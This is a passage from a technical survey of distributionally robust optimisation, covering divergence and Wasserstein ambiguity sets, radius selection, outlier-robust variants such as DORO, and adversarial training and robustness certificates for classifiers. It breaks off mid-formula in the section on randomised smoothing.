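- With the chi-squared divergence and δ = 0.1, it can raise a probability of about 1 in 2,200 to 1%. For bounded losses, the number of samples needed grows as 1/η², where η is the tolerated error, as it does for a mean.
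- With KL, it can raise a probability of 1 in six million to 1%, and one of less than 1 in 10⁴⁶ to 0.1%. The number of samples needed grows exponentially in 1/η.
- With total variation distance, it can add 5 percentage points to the probability of any possible event, however rare. No fixed number of samples is enough for every P.

For CVaR, Li's bound is 1/α times as large as for a mean, apart from logarithmic factors, because the estimate depends on only a share α of the data. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) finds a factor of 1/α in the error when losses are heavy-tailed. If only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, its error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), the rate for estimating a mean from such data.

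### Wasserstein balls move the examples

A divergence ball around the data contains no new examples, only new weights. A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move each example z to another point z′ at a cost c(z, z′), as long as the average cost is at most r. The duality theorem turns the search over distributions into a separate search for each example. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, state it for any loss that is bounded below and any lower semicontinuous cost with c(z, z) = 0:

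max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(z)] = min over λ > 0 of { λr + E_P[max over z′ of (ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′))] }

The number λ is the penalty per unit of movement. The right-hand side is always at least as large as the left. If the adversary's average movement, measured by c, is at most r, then E[ℓ(z′)] is at most λr + E[ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′)], and the inner maximum is at least ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′). Proving that the two sides are equal is harder.

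Now let the cost be the distance ‖z − z′‖, and suppose the loss has a Lipschitz constant of L. Moving an example by one unit then raises its loss by at most L. At a price of λ = L, no move is worth its cost, so the inner maximum is ℓ(z) and

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + rL

The bound is exact if the loss is convex in z and examples may move anywhere. If the multiplier on distance is below L, then in some direction the loss eventually rises faster than the multiplier times the distance moved, and the inner maximum is infinite. The smallest multiplier that keeps the maximum finite is therefore L. If inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, the penalty rL may overstate the worst case.

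For a linear model with the absolute error |y − θᵀx| and fixed outputs y, L is a norm of θ. With θ = (3, 4) and r = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 if the cost is the ordinary distance. If the cost is the largest change in any one input, the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, which is the Lasso's penalty. Blanchet and colleagues report the same result for classifiers with the hinge or logistic loss.

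The squared error has no finite Lipschitz constant, and with this cost its worst case is infinite. By moving a share p of the data a distance r/p, the adversary adds a term of order r²/p to the average loss, which grows without limit as p shrinks. The remedy is to charge for squared distance. If the average squared distance is at most δ, the worst case is

(√(mean squared error) + √δ ‖θ‖)²

For n examples and ordinary distance, this gives the same θ as the robust least-squares problem of the previous section, with an error matrix of size at most √(nδ). An adversary who chooses a distribution can therefore do no more damage in this case than one who perturbs the data matrix.

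For small balls and smooth losses in general, the penalty under a squared transport cost is about √δ times the root mean square of the loss's gradient with respect to the example. A Wasserstein ball therefore penalises a model whose loss would jump after a small change to any example, while a divergence ball adds no penalty if that model has the same loss, say 2, on every example.

Birrell and Shen study ambiguity sets in which an adversary first moves each example and then gives more weight to the ones that have become most harmful.

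### Choosing the radius

The obvious rule is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution P with, say, 95% probability. Then, with at least that probability, the worst-case loss of each model is an upper bound on its true risk, for all models at once. This guarantee holds for any sample size and doesn't depend on how complex the models are.

However, the rule requires a very large ball. In d > 2 dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between a sample and P shrinks only as n^(−1/d), because the sample leaves most of the space empty. Kuhn and colleagues note that halving the radius takes 2^d times as much data, and that this rate is essentially the best possible. With a million examples in 100 dimensions, n^(−1/d) is 0.87, compared with 0.001 for 1/√n. For divergence balls, the rule fails altogether when P is continuous, because reweighting a finite sample cannot produce a continuous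 distribution.

Researchers have found several ways to justify a much smaller ball. Blanchet and colleagues describe one in which the ball need only contain some distribution with the same best θ as P. For example, when θ is a mean, shifting every data point by the error of the sample mean gives data with exactly the right mean. With a million points in 100 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, the shift is about 0.01. The radius can therefore shrink as 1/√n, and the values of θ that are best for some distribution in the ball form a confidence region.

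John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong chose a chi-squared ball of radius δ = k/n. By the formula above, the worst-case mean is the sample mean plus √(2k) standard errors, which is the upper end of a confidence interval for the average loss. For one fixed model and 95% confidence, k is 1.35, so the radius is only 0.0135 with 100 examples. Because training compares many models, k must grow with their complexity for the bound to hold for all of them. Rui Gao proved a similar result for Wasserstein balls, in which the loss's gradient replaces its standard deviation.

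| Reason for the radius | Its size | What it guarantees | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball contains P | n^(−1/d) | Upper bound on the risk | Finite |
| Ball contains a distribution with the same best θ | 1/√n | Confidence region for θ | Asymptotic |
| Gao, Wasserstein | 1/√n | Upper bound on the risk, up to a small error | Finite |
| Duchi and Namkoong, chi-squared | 1/n | Upper bound on the risk, up to a small error | Finite |

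The chi-squared radius measures a squared deviation, so a chi-squared radius of 1/n corresponds to a Wasserstein radius of 1/√n. Finite-sample results for small balls usually need strong assumptions, such as bounded losses or light tails.

Several recent papers also drop the requirement that the ball contain P. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) directly considers the probability that a decision's loss exceeds the predicted loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) replaces the Wasserstein distance with one targeted at the problem. It obtains errors of order 1/√n in any dimension, up to logarithmic factors, even for some kinds of dependent or corrupted data.

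### Does DRO beat ERM when nothing shifts?

If future data come from the same distribution as the training data, DRO usually gains little. When the radius shrinks as in the last three rows of the table, the DRO estimate has the same large-sample variance as ERM, plus a bias of order 1/√n. Blanchet and colleagues concede that this criticism is valid if one judges estimators by mean squared error alone.

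Lam and Wang (2026), in *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, prove a broader limit that also covers regularisation. Under standard conditions, the excess risk of ERM (its risk minus the lowest possible risk) is about C/n. If a method in their class has a radius or penalty that shrinks to zero as the data grow, it cannot reduce C and can improve only the next term, of order 1/n². A fixed radius can reduce C only if the method uses correct additional information. For DRO, this means that the worst-case problem must have the same solution as the original problem under the true distribution.

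In linear regression, whether the ball helps depends on both the loss and the noise. With normal noise, a chi-squared ball of any radius cannot reduce C for least squares, but it can for least absolute deviations, because the extra weight on large errors moves the estimate from the median towards the mean, which is more efficient for normal data. With Laplace noise, whose density falls off like e^(−|t|), least absolute deviations cannot improve, and least squares can improve only by minimising the best case over the ball, which gives large errors less weight. With exponential noise, which is skewed, neither method improves.

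### What DRO offers when the distribution shifts

A radius that shrinks to zero cannot protect against a shift that stays the same size. Similarly, Gotoh and colleagues point out that more data removes a Bayesian model's sensitivity to errors in its parameters, but not to errors in the form of the distribution given those parameters.

Birrell and Shen prove that, for a fixed radius, the lowest worst-case loss around the sample is close to the lowest around the true distribution P. With losses between 0 and 1 and a sample of 10,000, there is at most a 0.03% chance that the sample value exceeds the true one by more than 0.02 plus a term for model complexity. The same bound holds for errors in the other direction. This finite-sample result shows that training solves the intended problem, but not that the radius suits the shift that will occur.

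Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the excess loss on a particular new distribution T. For a Wasserstein ball around the training distribution, the bound is

L × (distance from the ball to T) + a penalty that grows with r + terms that do not depend on r

For ERM, the first term is L times the full distance to T, and there is no penalty. If L is 1, T lies 0.5 away and r is 0.3, the first term falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the larger ball lowers the bound if the penalty is below 0.3. Earlier bounds only got worse as r increased, so they gave no reason to choose a large radius. But these are upper bounds, and a lower bound on ERM's error in one example does not establish that DRO will do better on a given shift.

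Choosing the radius still requires knowledge about the shift. Li and colleagues find that DRO suits cases where one knows the size of the shift but not its direction. If one knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, an alternative called robust satisficing can do better. The user sets an acceptable average loss, and the method minimises how fast the loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the data.

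### Training with stochastic gradients

In principle, training with a divergence ball needs only one change to gradient descent. At each step, the program computes all n losses, finds the adversary's weights w₁, …, wₙ, and moves θ against the weighted gradient

Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓ(θ, zᵢ)

AdaBoost, a classic algorithm that repeatedly raises the weights of misclassified examples, is a special case of this scheme.

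When training uses small random batches, the worst case within a batch is a biased estimate of the worst case overall. For example, with α = 1/2 and losses of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the true CVaR is 6.5. In a batch of two, the worst half is the larger loss, which averages 6.33 over the six possible pairs. With batches of one, the average is 4 and the method is equivalent to ERM. Larger batches reduce the bias. For convex losses, Blanchet and colleagues report a batch method by Daniel Levy and co-authors whose total computation does not depend on the size of the data set or the dimension.

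Another solution is to train on the dual problem:

min over θ, λ ≥ 0 and μ of λδ + μ + E[λφ*((ℓ − μ)/λ)]

where φ*(s) is the largest value of st − φ(t) over t ≥ 0. This objective is an ordinary average over examples, so batches give unbiased gradients. However, those gradients can be very noisy. For CVaR with α = 1%, about 99 examples in 100 contribute nothing to the gradient for θ, and each of the others has a weight of 100. With KL and λ = 0.5, an example with a loss of 10 has about nine million times the weight of one with a loss of 2.

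Wasserstein balls pose a different difficulty, because the program must find the worst z′ for every example. If the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions of z, a standard solver can often solve the whole problem as a convex program. For a neural network, the search problem is generally not concave, so gradient ascent may miss the worst point. If the penalty on perturbations is λ times their squared distance and the loss is smooth, a large enough λ makes the problem concave, but a large λ corresponds to a small ball. At larger radii, training protects only against the perturbations that the search finds, as in adversarial training.

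## Should a learner trust its hardest examples or discard them?

The earlier model, with losses of 1, 2, 3 and 10 on four examples, has an average loss of 4. Trimming the worst quarter of the data lowers the average to 2 by discarding the fourth example, which then no longer affects training. DRO gives that example more weight, which pushes the model to fit it. With the small chi-squared ball of the previous section, the weighted average rises to 5.58.

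A learner can be right to trust its hardest examples or to discard them, depending on why they are hard. Suppose a model predicts how long hospital patients will stay, and its loss is 10 on the fourth patient, whose recorded stay is 100 days. If a clerk entered 100 days instead of 10, the model should ignore the record. If the patient has a rare disease that takes 100 days to treat, and the model will face more such patients, the record deserves extra weight.

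### The order of moves

Blanchet and colleagues attribute the conflict to timing. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the distribution shifts after the statistician chooses θ, so an imagined opponent, "nature", can respond to that choice. The statistician therefore prepares for the worst case by solving a min-max problem.

With contamination, nature moves first and can't respond to the statistician's choice. The statistician can therefore try to undo the damage. Blanchet and colleagues define a rectification set ℛ of distributions that the data might have had before the corruption, and take the most favourable one:

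min over θ of min over Q in ℛ of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)]

This optimism makes sense if corruption usually raises the loss, as gross errors do, but an error that fits the model well stays in the data.

### Trimming and the median as best cases

Let ℛ contain every reweighting of the n examples in which no weight exceeds 1/((1−ε)n). Trimming minimises the lowest weighted average loss over ℛ, which ignores the share ε of the data with the largest losses. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest weighted average instead. For example, suppose four examples have losses 1, 2, 3 and 10, and ε = 1/4. The lowest average is 2, with a weight of 1/3 on each of the losses 1, 2 and 3. The highest is 5, with the same weight on each of 2, 3 and 10, and it equals the conditional value at risk (CVaR) for α = 3/4.

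With the squared loss, this min-min problem is least trimmed squares, as both *Optimistic Robust Optimization With Applications To Machine Learning* (2017) and *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) point out.

The median takes a different set. Blanchet and colleagues report a result by Jiang and Xie, who minimise Σ ωᵢ(θ − xᵢ)² over θ and over positive weights with Σ 1/ωᵢ = n². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

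(Σ |θ − xᵢ|)² ≤ Σ ωᵢ(θ − xᵢ)² × Σ 1/ωᵢ

so the best case is the square of the average absolute deviation, which the median minimises. The best weights are proportional to 1/|θ − xᵢ|, so an observation ten times as far away gets a tenth of the weight. These weights need not add up to 1, and the condition on them doesn't describe any obvious way for data to go wrong. It looks like a set chosen to produce the median.

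Min-min problems are usually hard to solve because a minimum of convex functions, unlike a maximum, usually isn't convex. For example, if a statistician can discard any two of the measurements 0, 1, 10 and 12, the average squared loss of the other two has local minima at θ = 0.5, 5.5 and 11, with values of 0.25, 20.25 and 1. A search that starts near 12 will stop at 11, even though the loss is lowest at 0.5. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) looks for the best fit with branch and bound, which rules out many subsets at a time.

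An optimistic estimator can still achieve the best possible error rate, as Blanchet and colleagues show for data with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Here ℛ contains the distributions that are close to the data and have means that hardly move when a small share of the probability is removed. The estimator picks the distribution in ℛ with the smallest total variance and reports its mean. The error is of order ε√log(1/ε) plus the usual sampling error.

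### How Huber's minimax theorem fits in

Huber's theorem looks like a counterexample to this account, because Huber minimised a worst case and got an estimator that gives outliers less weight. In his game, the statistician chooses the estimator and an adversary chooses the error distribution. Neither gains by changing only their own choice, so the game's value doesn't depend on who moves first.

In DRO, the model's loss is its average over nature's distribution. In Huber's problem, that distribution only produces the data, and the error is the estimate's distance from the true centre, so fitting an outlier well does not in itself reduce the error.

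The two statements also apply at different stages. Huber compared rules before any data arrive, whereas a min-min problem is one possible rule for handling the data. Huber's own estimator is both. Its loss satisfies

ρ(r) = min over s of (r − s)²/2 + k|s|

so the statistician may correct each observation by an amount s at a price of k per unit. In the earlier example with five values near 10 and one of 50, the estimate of 10.3 comes from correcting 50 to 11.3 and taking the mean. This min-min problem is convex, because the price rises steadily with the size of the correction.

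A guarantee still needs the minimax form, which fixes the rule first and then takes the worst case. If a statistician could choose the rule after nature had fixed both P and its corruption, they could simply report the right answer. So although Blanchet and colleagues write robust statistics as a max-min game, they also use the minimax form to define the best possible error rate.

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, object that the min-min approach relies for its justification on the older estimators it reproduces. They trace the conflict to a missing assumption about P. If P may be any distribution, the observed outliers could be genuine, and the worst case puts more weight on large losses. If P must belong to a known family, such as normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, a distribution with a lump of probability far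 from the rest is ruled out. For many such families, Chan and colleagues prove that the set of remaining candidates is never wider than a confidence interval around Huber's estimator. A worst-case method can therefore resist outliers without any optimism, but only with an assumption about P.

### Trimming first, then reweighting

Real data can contain both errors and neglected groups. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed in *DORO* how badly DRO can handle this combination. They used COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. DRO was less accurate than ERM, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. After they removed the 1,000 examples that ERM fitted worst, DRO became accurate and stable. Those examples surely included hard but genuine cases, so a second test gives stronger evidence that errors harm DRO. They flipped 20% of the remaining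 labels, which barely affected ERM but made DRO much worse again.

Their method, DORO, minimises the DRO risk around the most favourable distribution P′ that could have produced the data under Huber's model:

min over θ and P′ of max over Q near P′ of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)]

An outlier-robust version of CVaR discards the share ε of the data with the largest losses, then averages the losses in the worst share α of the rest. With losses of 1, 2, 3 and 10, ε = 1/4 and α = 1/3, it discards the example with loss 10 and trains on the one with loss 3. In practice, the training program applies both steps within each batch.

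If the mean squared loss is finite, the CVaR of DORO's solution on clean data exceeds the lowest possible value by at most order √ε. With finite fourth moments, the excess is of order ε^(3/4) for CVaR and ε^(1/4) for the chi-squared version. Zhai and colleagues prove that these rates are the best possible. Their bound for the worst-served group is much weaker. It is the larger of three times the DORO risk and 3σ√(ε/(1−ε))/α, where σ² is an upper bound on the mean squared loss and α is the smallest group's share. At ε = 1% and α = 10%, the second term is about 3σ. The theorems apply to the exact minimiser, which the batch algorithm may not find.

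They then tested DORO on COMPAS, CelebA (face photographs, classified by hair colour) and CivilComments (online comments, checked for toxicity). The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst-served group.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
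| Chi-squared DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO beats the matching DRO method in every comparison, though the 0.6-point gain for chi-squared on CelebA is well within the margin of error. On COMPAS, DORO beats plain ERM by at most 0.4 points.

These results also depended on group labels. Zhai and colleagues trained without them but used them in the validation data to choose the settings and the final model, and found no satisfactory way to choose without them. ε also has to be chosen carefully. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst-served group peaked at ε = 0.5% and then fell. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of that data set, so trimming 1% could in principle discard all of it.

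Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extended the idea to models that predict how long patients will survive. The usual loss for such models compares patients with one another, so the method can't rank examples by individual loss. Instead, it uses gradient steps to adjust two sets of weights, one to discount suspected outliers and one to stress the hardest remaining cases. When each example has its own loss, the method reduces to CVaR-DORO.

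Kim and colleagues scored models by the C-index, which is roughly the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. In a simulation with 2% outliers and a minority group of 8%, the worst group's score was about 0.55 for a standard model and 0.70 for theirs. On breast cancer data with artificial outliers, linear models scored 0.50 with standard training, 0.57 with DRO and 0.61 with the new method. On a second medical data set, the new method gained only about 0.01, less than the variation between runs, and its predicted survival probabilities were less accurate. Kim and colleagues chose their settings without group labels, which makes this a more realistic test than the one for DORO.

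### Outlier-robust Wasserstein balls

Outliers cause a different problem for Wasserstein DRO. If 1% of the data lie 1,000 units from where they belong, moving them back shifts the data by an average of 10 units per example. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) notes that the ball must then have a very large radius to contain the true distribution. A ball that large also contains many harmful distributions that will never occur.

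Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, changed the distance so that it leaves out the share ε of the probability that is most expensive to move. That alone would let nature put a share ε anywhere, so they also require the candidate distributions to have limited variance. If the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction and the best model's loss has a Lipschitz constant of L, the excess risk is at most of order

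L(ρ + √(dε))

where ρ is the radius and d the dimension. No method can improve on this in general. When the best model's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the data, k replaces d. For linear regression k is 1, so at ε = 1% and d = 100 the second term falls from 1 to 0.1. However, the radius must also cover the distance between the clean sample and P, which again calls for a very large ball in high dimensions.

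The user must know, at least roughly, the size of the ordinary shift and either ε or the variance limit. In regressions with 10% corrupted data, the method had low excess risk as long as the assumed ε was at least the true one. Nietert and colleagues designed this corruption so that it could make the error of standard Wasserstein DRO arbitrarily large, which makes the comparison weak evidence about ordinary errors. In a similar test with 20% corruption, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* found that standard Wasserstein DRO barely improved with more data. The outlier-robust version worked reasonably well in low dimensions but lost its advantage as the dimension grew.

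*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) raises the more basic objection that the outlier-robust problem turns into a variant of CVaR as the radius shrinks to zero. Without the variance limit, the losses 1, 2, 3 and 10 with ε = 1/4 would give an average of 5, compared with 4 under ERM. This doesn't refute the error bound, but it means the protection against outliers comes from the variance limit.

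### Treating the two problems separately

Li and colleagues use a different method for each problem. They handle the later shift with the penalty form of Wasserstein DRO, which adds a penalty of ρζ‖w‖ when the loss is convex and changes by at most ζ per unit of the prediction wᵀx. This leaves an ordinary training problem with corrupted data.

The algorithm for solving this problem expresses each loss as a maximum over a number βᵢ between −ζ and ζ. The inputs then affect the update of w only through the average of βᵢxᵢ, which a robust mean estimator similar to the filter can compute. The algorithm alternates between updating w and updating the βᵢ.

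Even under the strong contamination model, the worst-case risk of the result is within order σζ‖w*‖√ε of the lowest possible, where w* is the best solution and σ² bounds the variance of the inputs in any direction. The method needs about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, and makes no assumptions about the labels. The problem reduces to ordinary robust learning when ρ = 0 and to ordinary DRO when ε = 0.

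This is the cleanest of the three approaches, but it covers only linear predictors and excludes the squared loss. It also does not resolve the dilemma over the fourth patient, because the ball protects against small changes in every patient's data but does not give a rare disease more weight.

### What the data cannot reveal

No algorithm can always tell an error from a rare case, however much data it has. Suppose 99% of recorded values are 0 and 1% are 100. The true mean is 0 if the large values are errors and 1 if they are genuine. The records look the same in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. DORO assumes that errors have larger losses than rare cases, which the training data cannot confirm.

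Distinguishing real extremes from errors requires information from elsewhere. Knowledge of the subject may set limits on genuine values, so that a patient's recorded age of 300 can be identified as an error. A second, independent measurement will usually reproduce a real extreme but not a typing error. Group labels, even for a small validation set, show whether trimming is mainly removing people from one group.

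Checking the hardest examples by hand can also be enough. In a data set of 10,000 records, the 1% with the highest loss is only 100 records. Someone can compare these with the original files, correct the errors and keep the rare cases, so the learner no longer has to treat both the same way.

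## Does adversarial training deliver what robust optimisation promises?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. With images, the change is often too small to see. The usual defence is adversarial training, which treats each training input as uncertain, much as robust optimisation treats the coefficients of a constraint:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ in S of ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

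Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label and S is the set of permitted perturbations. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this formulation standard. The most common S lets each coordinate change by at most r. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, researchers usually set r = 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

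Adversarial training is also a form of DRO. The Wasserstein balls described earlier limit the average distance that examples move. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) explain in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* that adversarial training corresponds to a "type-∞" ball, in which no example may move further than r. The adversary therefore can't leave some examples alone to move others further.

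### Why tiny changes matter

A linear classifier predicts a label y of 1 or −1 from the sign of wᵀx + v. Its margin y(wᵀx + v) is positive when the prediction is right. Adding a perturbation δ to x changes the margin by the sum of the terms y wⱼδⱼ. If each δⱼ has size at most r, each term is at its lowest, −r|wⱼ|, when δⱼ has size r and the opposite sign to y wⱼ. The largest possible drop in the margin is therefore r‖w‖₁.

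With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and r = 8/255, the drop is

3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.96

If each input instead moves up or down by r at random, the margin typically changes by 0.017. The worst-case change is about 55 (√3,072) times as large, and this ratio grows with the number of inputs. A model can therefore handle random noise well and still fail against a chosen perturbation of the same size.

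Since the inner maximum has a formula, adversarial training of a linear classifier with the hinge loss is a convex problem:

min over w, v of (1/n) Σᵢ max(1 − yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + v) + r‖w‖₁, 0)

*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) uses the same kind of formula for the exponential loss. The extra term, r‖w‖₁, looks like the Lasso's penalty, but it is inside the loss. With the hinge loss, if r‖w‖₁ is 0.96, an example with a margin of 1.5 has a loss of 0.46 instead of 0, while one with a margin of 3 still has a loss of 0. The term therefore has no effect once all the margins are large enough.

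### Searching for the worst perturbation

For a neural network, the loss is not a concave function of δ, so it can have many local maxima and no formula gives the largest. Training programs therefore use projected gradient ascent. It starts at a random point in S and repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, moving any coordinate that leaves its permitted range back to the boundary. The perturbed input then replaces the original in the training step.

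Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it found were far apart but had nearly equal losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find much worse perturbations, though they admitted that isolated higher maxima might exist.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) notes that this search accounts for all the extra computation in adversarial training. Ten steps require ten extra gradient calculations per model update. One-step methods need less computation but can fail abruptly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a one-step method with a ten-step one on CIFAR-100, a data set with 100 classes. At three smaller perturbation sizes, the one-step method's accuracy on perturbed images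 was within about a percentage point of the ten-step method's. At the largest size, the one-step method's accuracy was 0% and the ten-step method's was 4.13%.

### What Danskin's theorem justifies

After the search, the program holds the perturbation fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. The worst perturbation depends on θ, so holding it fixed isn't obviously correct. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1967.

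Let f(θ) be the maximum of h(θ, δ) over δ in a closed and bounded set, where h has a continuous gradient in θ. In the version given by *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020), the rate of change of f in a direction u is

f′(θ; u) = max over δ* of uᵀ∇h(θ, δ*)

where δ* ranges over all perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, then ∇h(θ, δ*) is the gradient of f, and the program may indeed hold δ* fixed.

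Neural networks may not meet these conditions. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the search misses the exact maximum. Even when the search finds a maximum, others may tie with it, and a step against the gradient at just one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose a model has parameters a and b and a loss of a + 2bδ, with δ between −1 and 1. Its worst-case loss is a + 2|b|, and at b = 0 every δ is equally bad. If the search returns δ = 1, the gradient is (1, 2). A descent step of 0.1 times this gradient lowers a by 0.1 but moves b to −0.2, so the worst-case loss rises by 0.3. A smaller step still raises it, but by less. Averaging the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 gives (1, 0), and a step against this average lowers the worst-case loss.

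Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the gradient at any worst perturbation gives a descent direction. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the corollary fails because a step that makes a model less sensitive to one perturbation may make it more sensitive to others.

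The error does no harm in convex problems. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains that in these problems the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of f, and subgradient descent with shrinking steps reaches the minimum even if some steps increase f. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected direction, which raised robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10. However, the ordinary method still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, both very common components, and the researchers could not explain why. The theory does have a gap, but it seems to matter little in practice.

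Theoretical results on the whole training process are mixed. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that even for a linear classifier, alternating between the most damaging perturbations and the best model against them may never converge, although a robust solution exists. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) proves that gradient descent produces a network nearly as robust on the training set as any reference network, provided the worst perturbation is found exactly at each step. The bound weakens as the parameters move away from their starting values.

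### Defences that only defeat a weak test

Any search for adversarial perturbations can miss the worst one, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. A defence can raise its score by making the search harder without making the model more robust. For example, if a text classifier's probabilities are extremely overconfident, the search may have almost no gradient to follow. *Extreme Miscalibration* calls this apparent robustness an illusion.

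RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four tests, and records any lower score that a stronger test produces. The 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues has held up well, scoring 46% on CIFAR-10 in their own test and 44.04% on RobustBench. But four defences published in 2019 and 2020 score between 0% and 1.35%. AutoAttack can also be too weak. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that suppresses small variations inside a network, scored 75.28% at first but lost first place when a test adapted to it lowered its score to 73.10%.

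### Certificates from bounds on the network

A certificate is a proof that no permitted perturbation can change the prediction on a particular input, though that prediction may still be wrong. As *Lipschitz Thinking* explains, deciding exactly whether a ReLU network is robust at a given point is NP-complete, so practical methods use proof techniques that need less computation but sometimes fail to certify a robust prediction.

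Convex relaxation replaces the set of outputs that a network can produce under allowed perturbations with a larger, simpler set. If the predicted class has the highest score everywhere in the larger set, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. Interval bound propagation, the least computationally demanding version, tracks a range for each signal. A linear layer with weights W and offset b turns a box of these ranges with centre μ and half-widths s into one with centre Wμ + b and half-widths |W|s. To pass a range through a ReLU unit, which outputs max(t, 0), the method applies that function to both ends. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the goal as a lower bound on the difference between the correct class's score and every other score. If all these bounds are positive, the correct class keeps the highest score under every allowed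 perturbation.

The ranges can be loose because they ignore how signals depend on one another. For example, if an input x lies between −1 and 1, the output max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) equals |x| and never exceeds 1. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so interval propagation puts the output between 0 and 2. A tighter relaxation uses lines to bound the units from above, with (x + 1)/2 for the first and (1 − x)/2 for the second. These bounds add up to 1, which is the correct maximum.

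Interval propagation takes less computation than methods that give tighter bounds, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that it is at the core of all recent leading methods for certified training. One likely reason is that training can favour weights for which its bounds are nearly tight.

The networks with a known Lipschitz constant L described earlier offer a different certificate. With several classes, no perturbation shorter than m/(√2 L) can change the prediction, where m is the gap between the two highest scores. A large gap is little evidence of robustness unless L is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* gives the example of a CIFAR-10 image on which a standard network's gap of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

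A certificate can also be wrong because of flaws in the program that computes it. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a formal check that exposed such flaws in a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of handwritten-digit test images, although adversarial examples existed within the certified radius.

### A certificate for a whole distribution

In 2018 Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi derived a certificate for the average loss from the Wasserstein duality theorem given earlier. If the average squared distance between a distribution Q and the training data is at most ρ, then for any λ > 0

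E_Q[ℓ] ≤ λρ + (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ of (ℓ(θ, x′, yᵢ) − λ‖x′ − xᵢ‖²)

The inner problem is concave for any λ above M/2, where M is the Lipschitz constant of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. Suppose the average of the inner problem's maxima is 0.3 at λ = 2. Then, for ρ = 0.05, no permitted distribution has an average loss above 0.3 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.4.

For a deep network, M may be very large. If M is 1,000, λ must exceed 500, and the term λρ alone is more than 25 at ρ = 0.05, so the certificate is useful only for tiny shifts. The certificate also requires a smooth loss, which rules out ReLU units, and it bounds the average loss without guaranteeing any particular prediction.

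A guarantee for new data also needs a term for sampling error, as in the bound by Birrell and Shen described earlier. Their bound also covers methods that let a perturbation leave the permitted ball at a growing penalty. Previous experiments found that this flexibility improves robustness.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier without examining its internals. It adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, runs the classifier on many noisy copies and reports the most common class. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the two most common classes under this noise. No perturbation shorter than

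R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))
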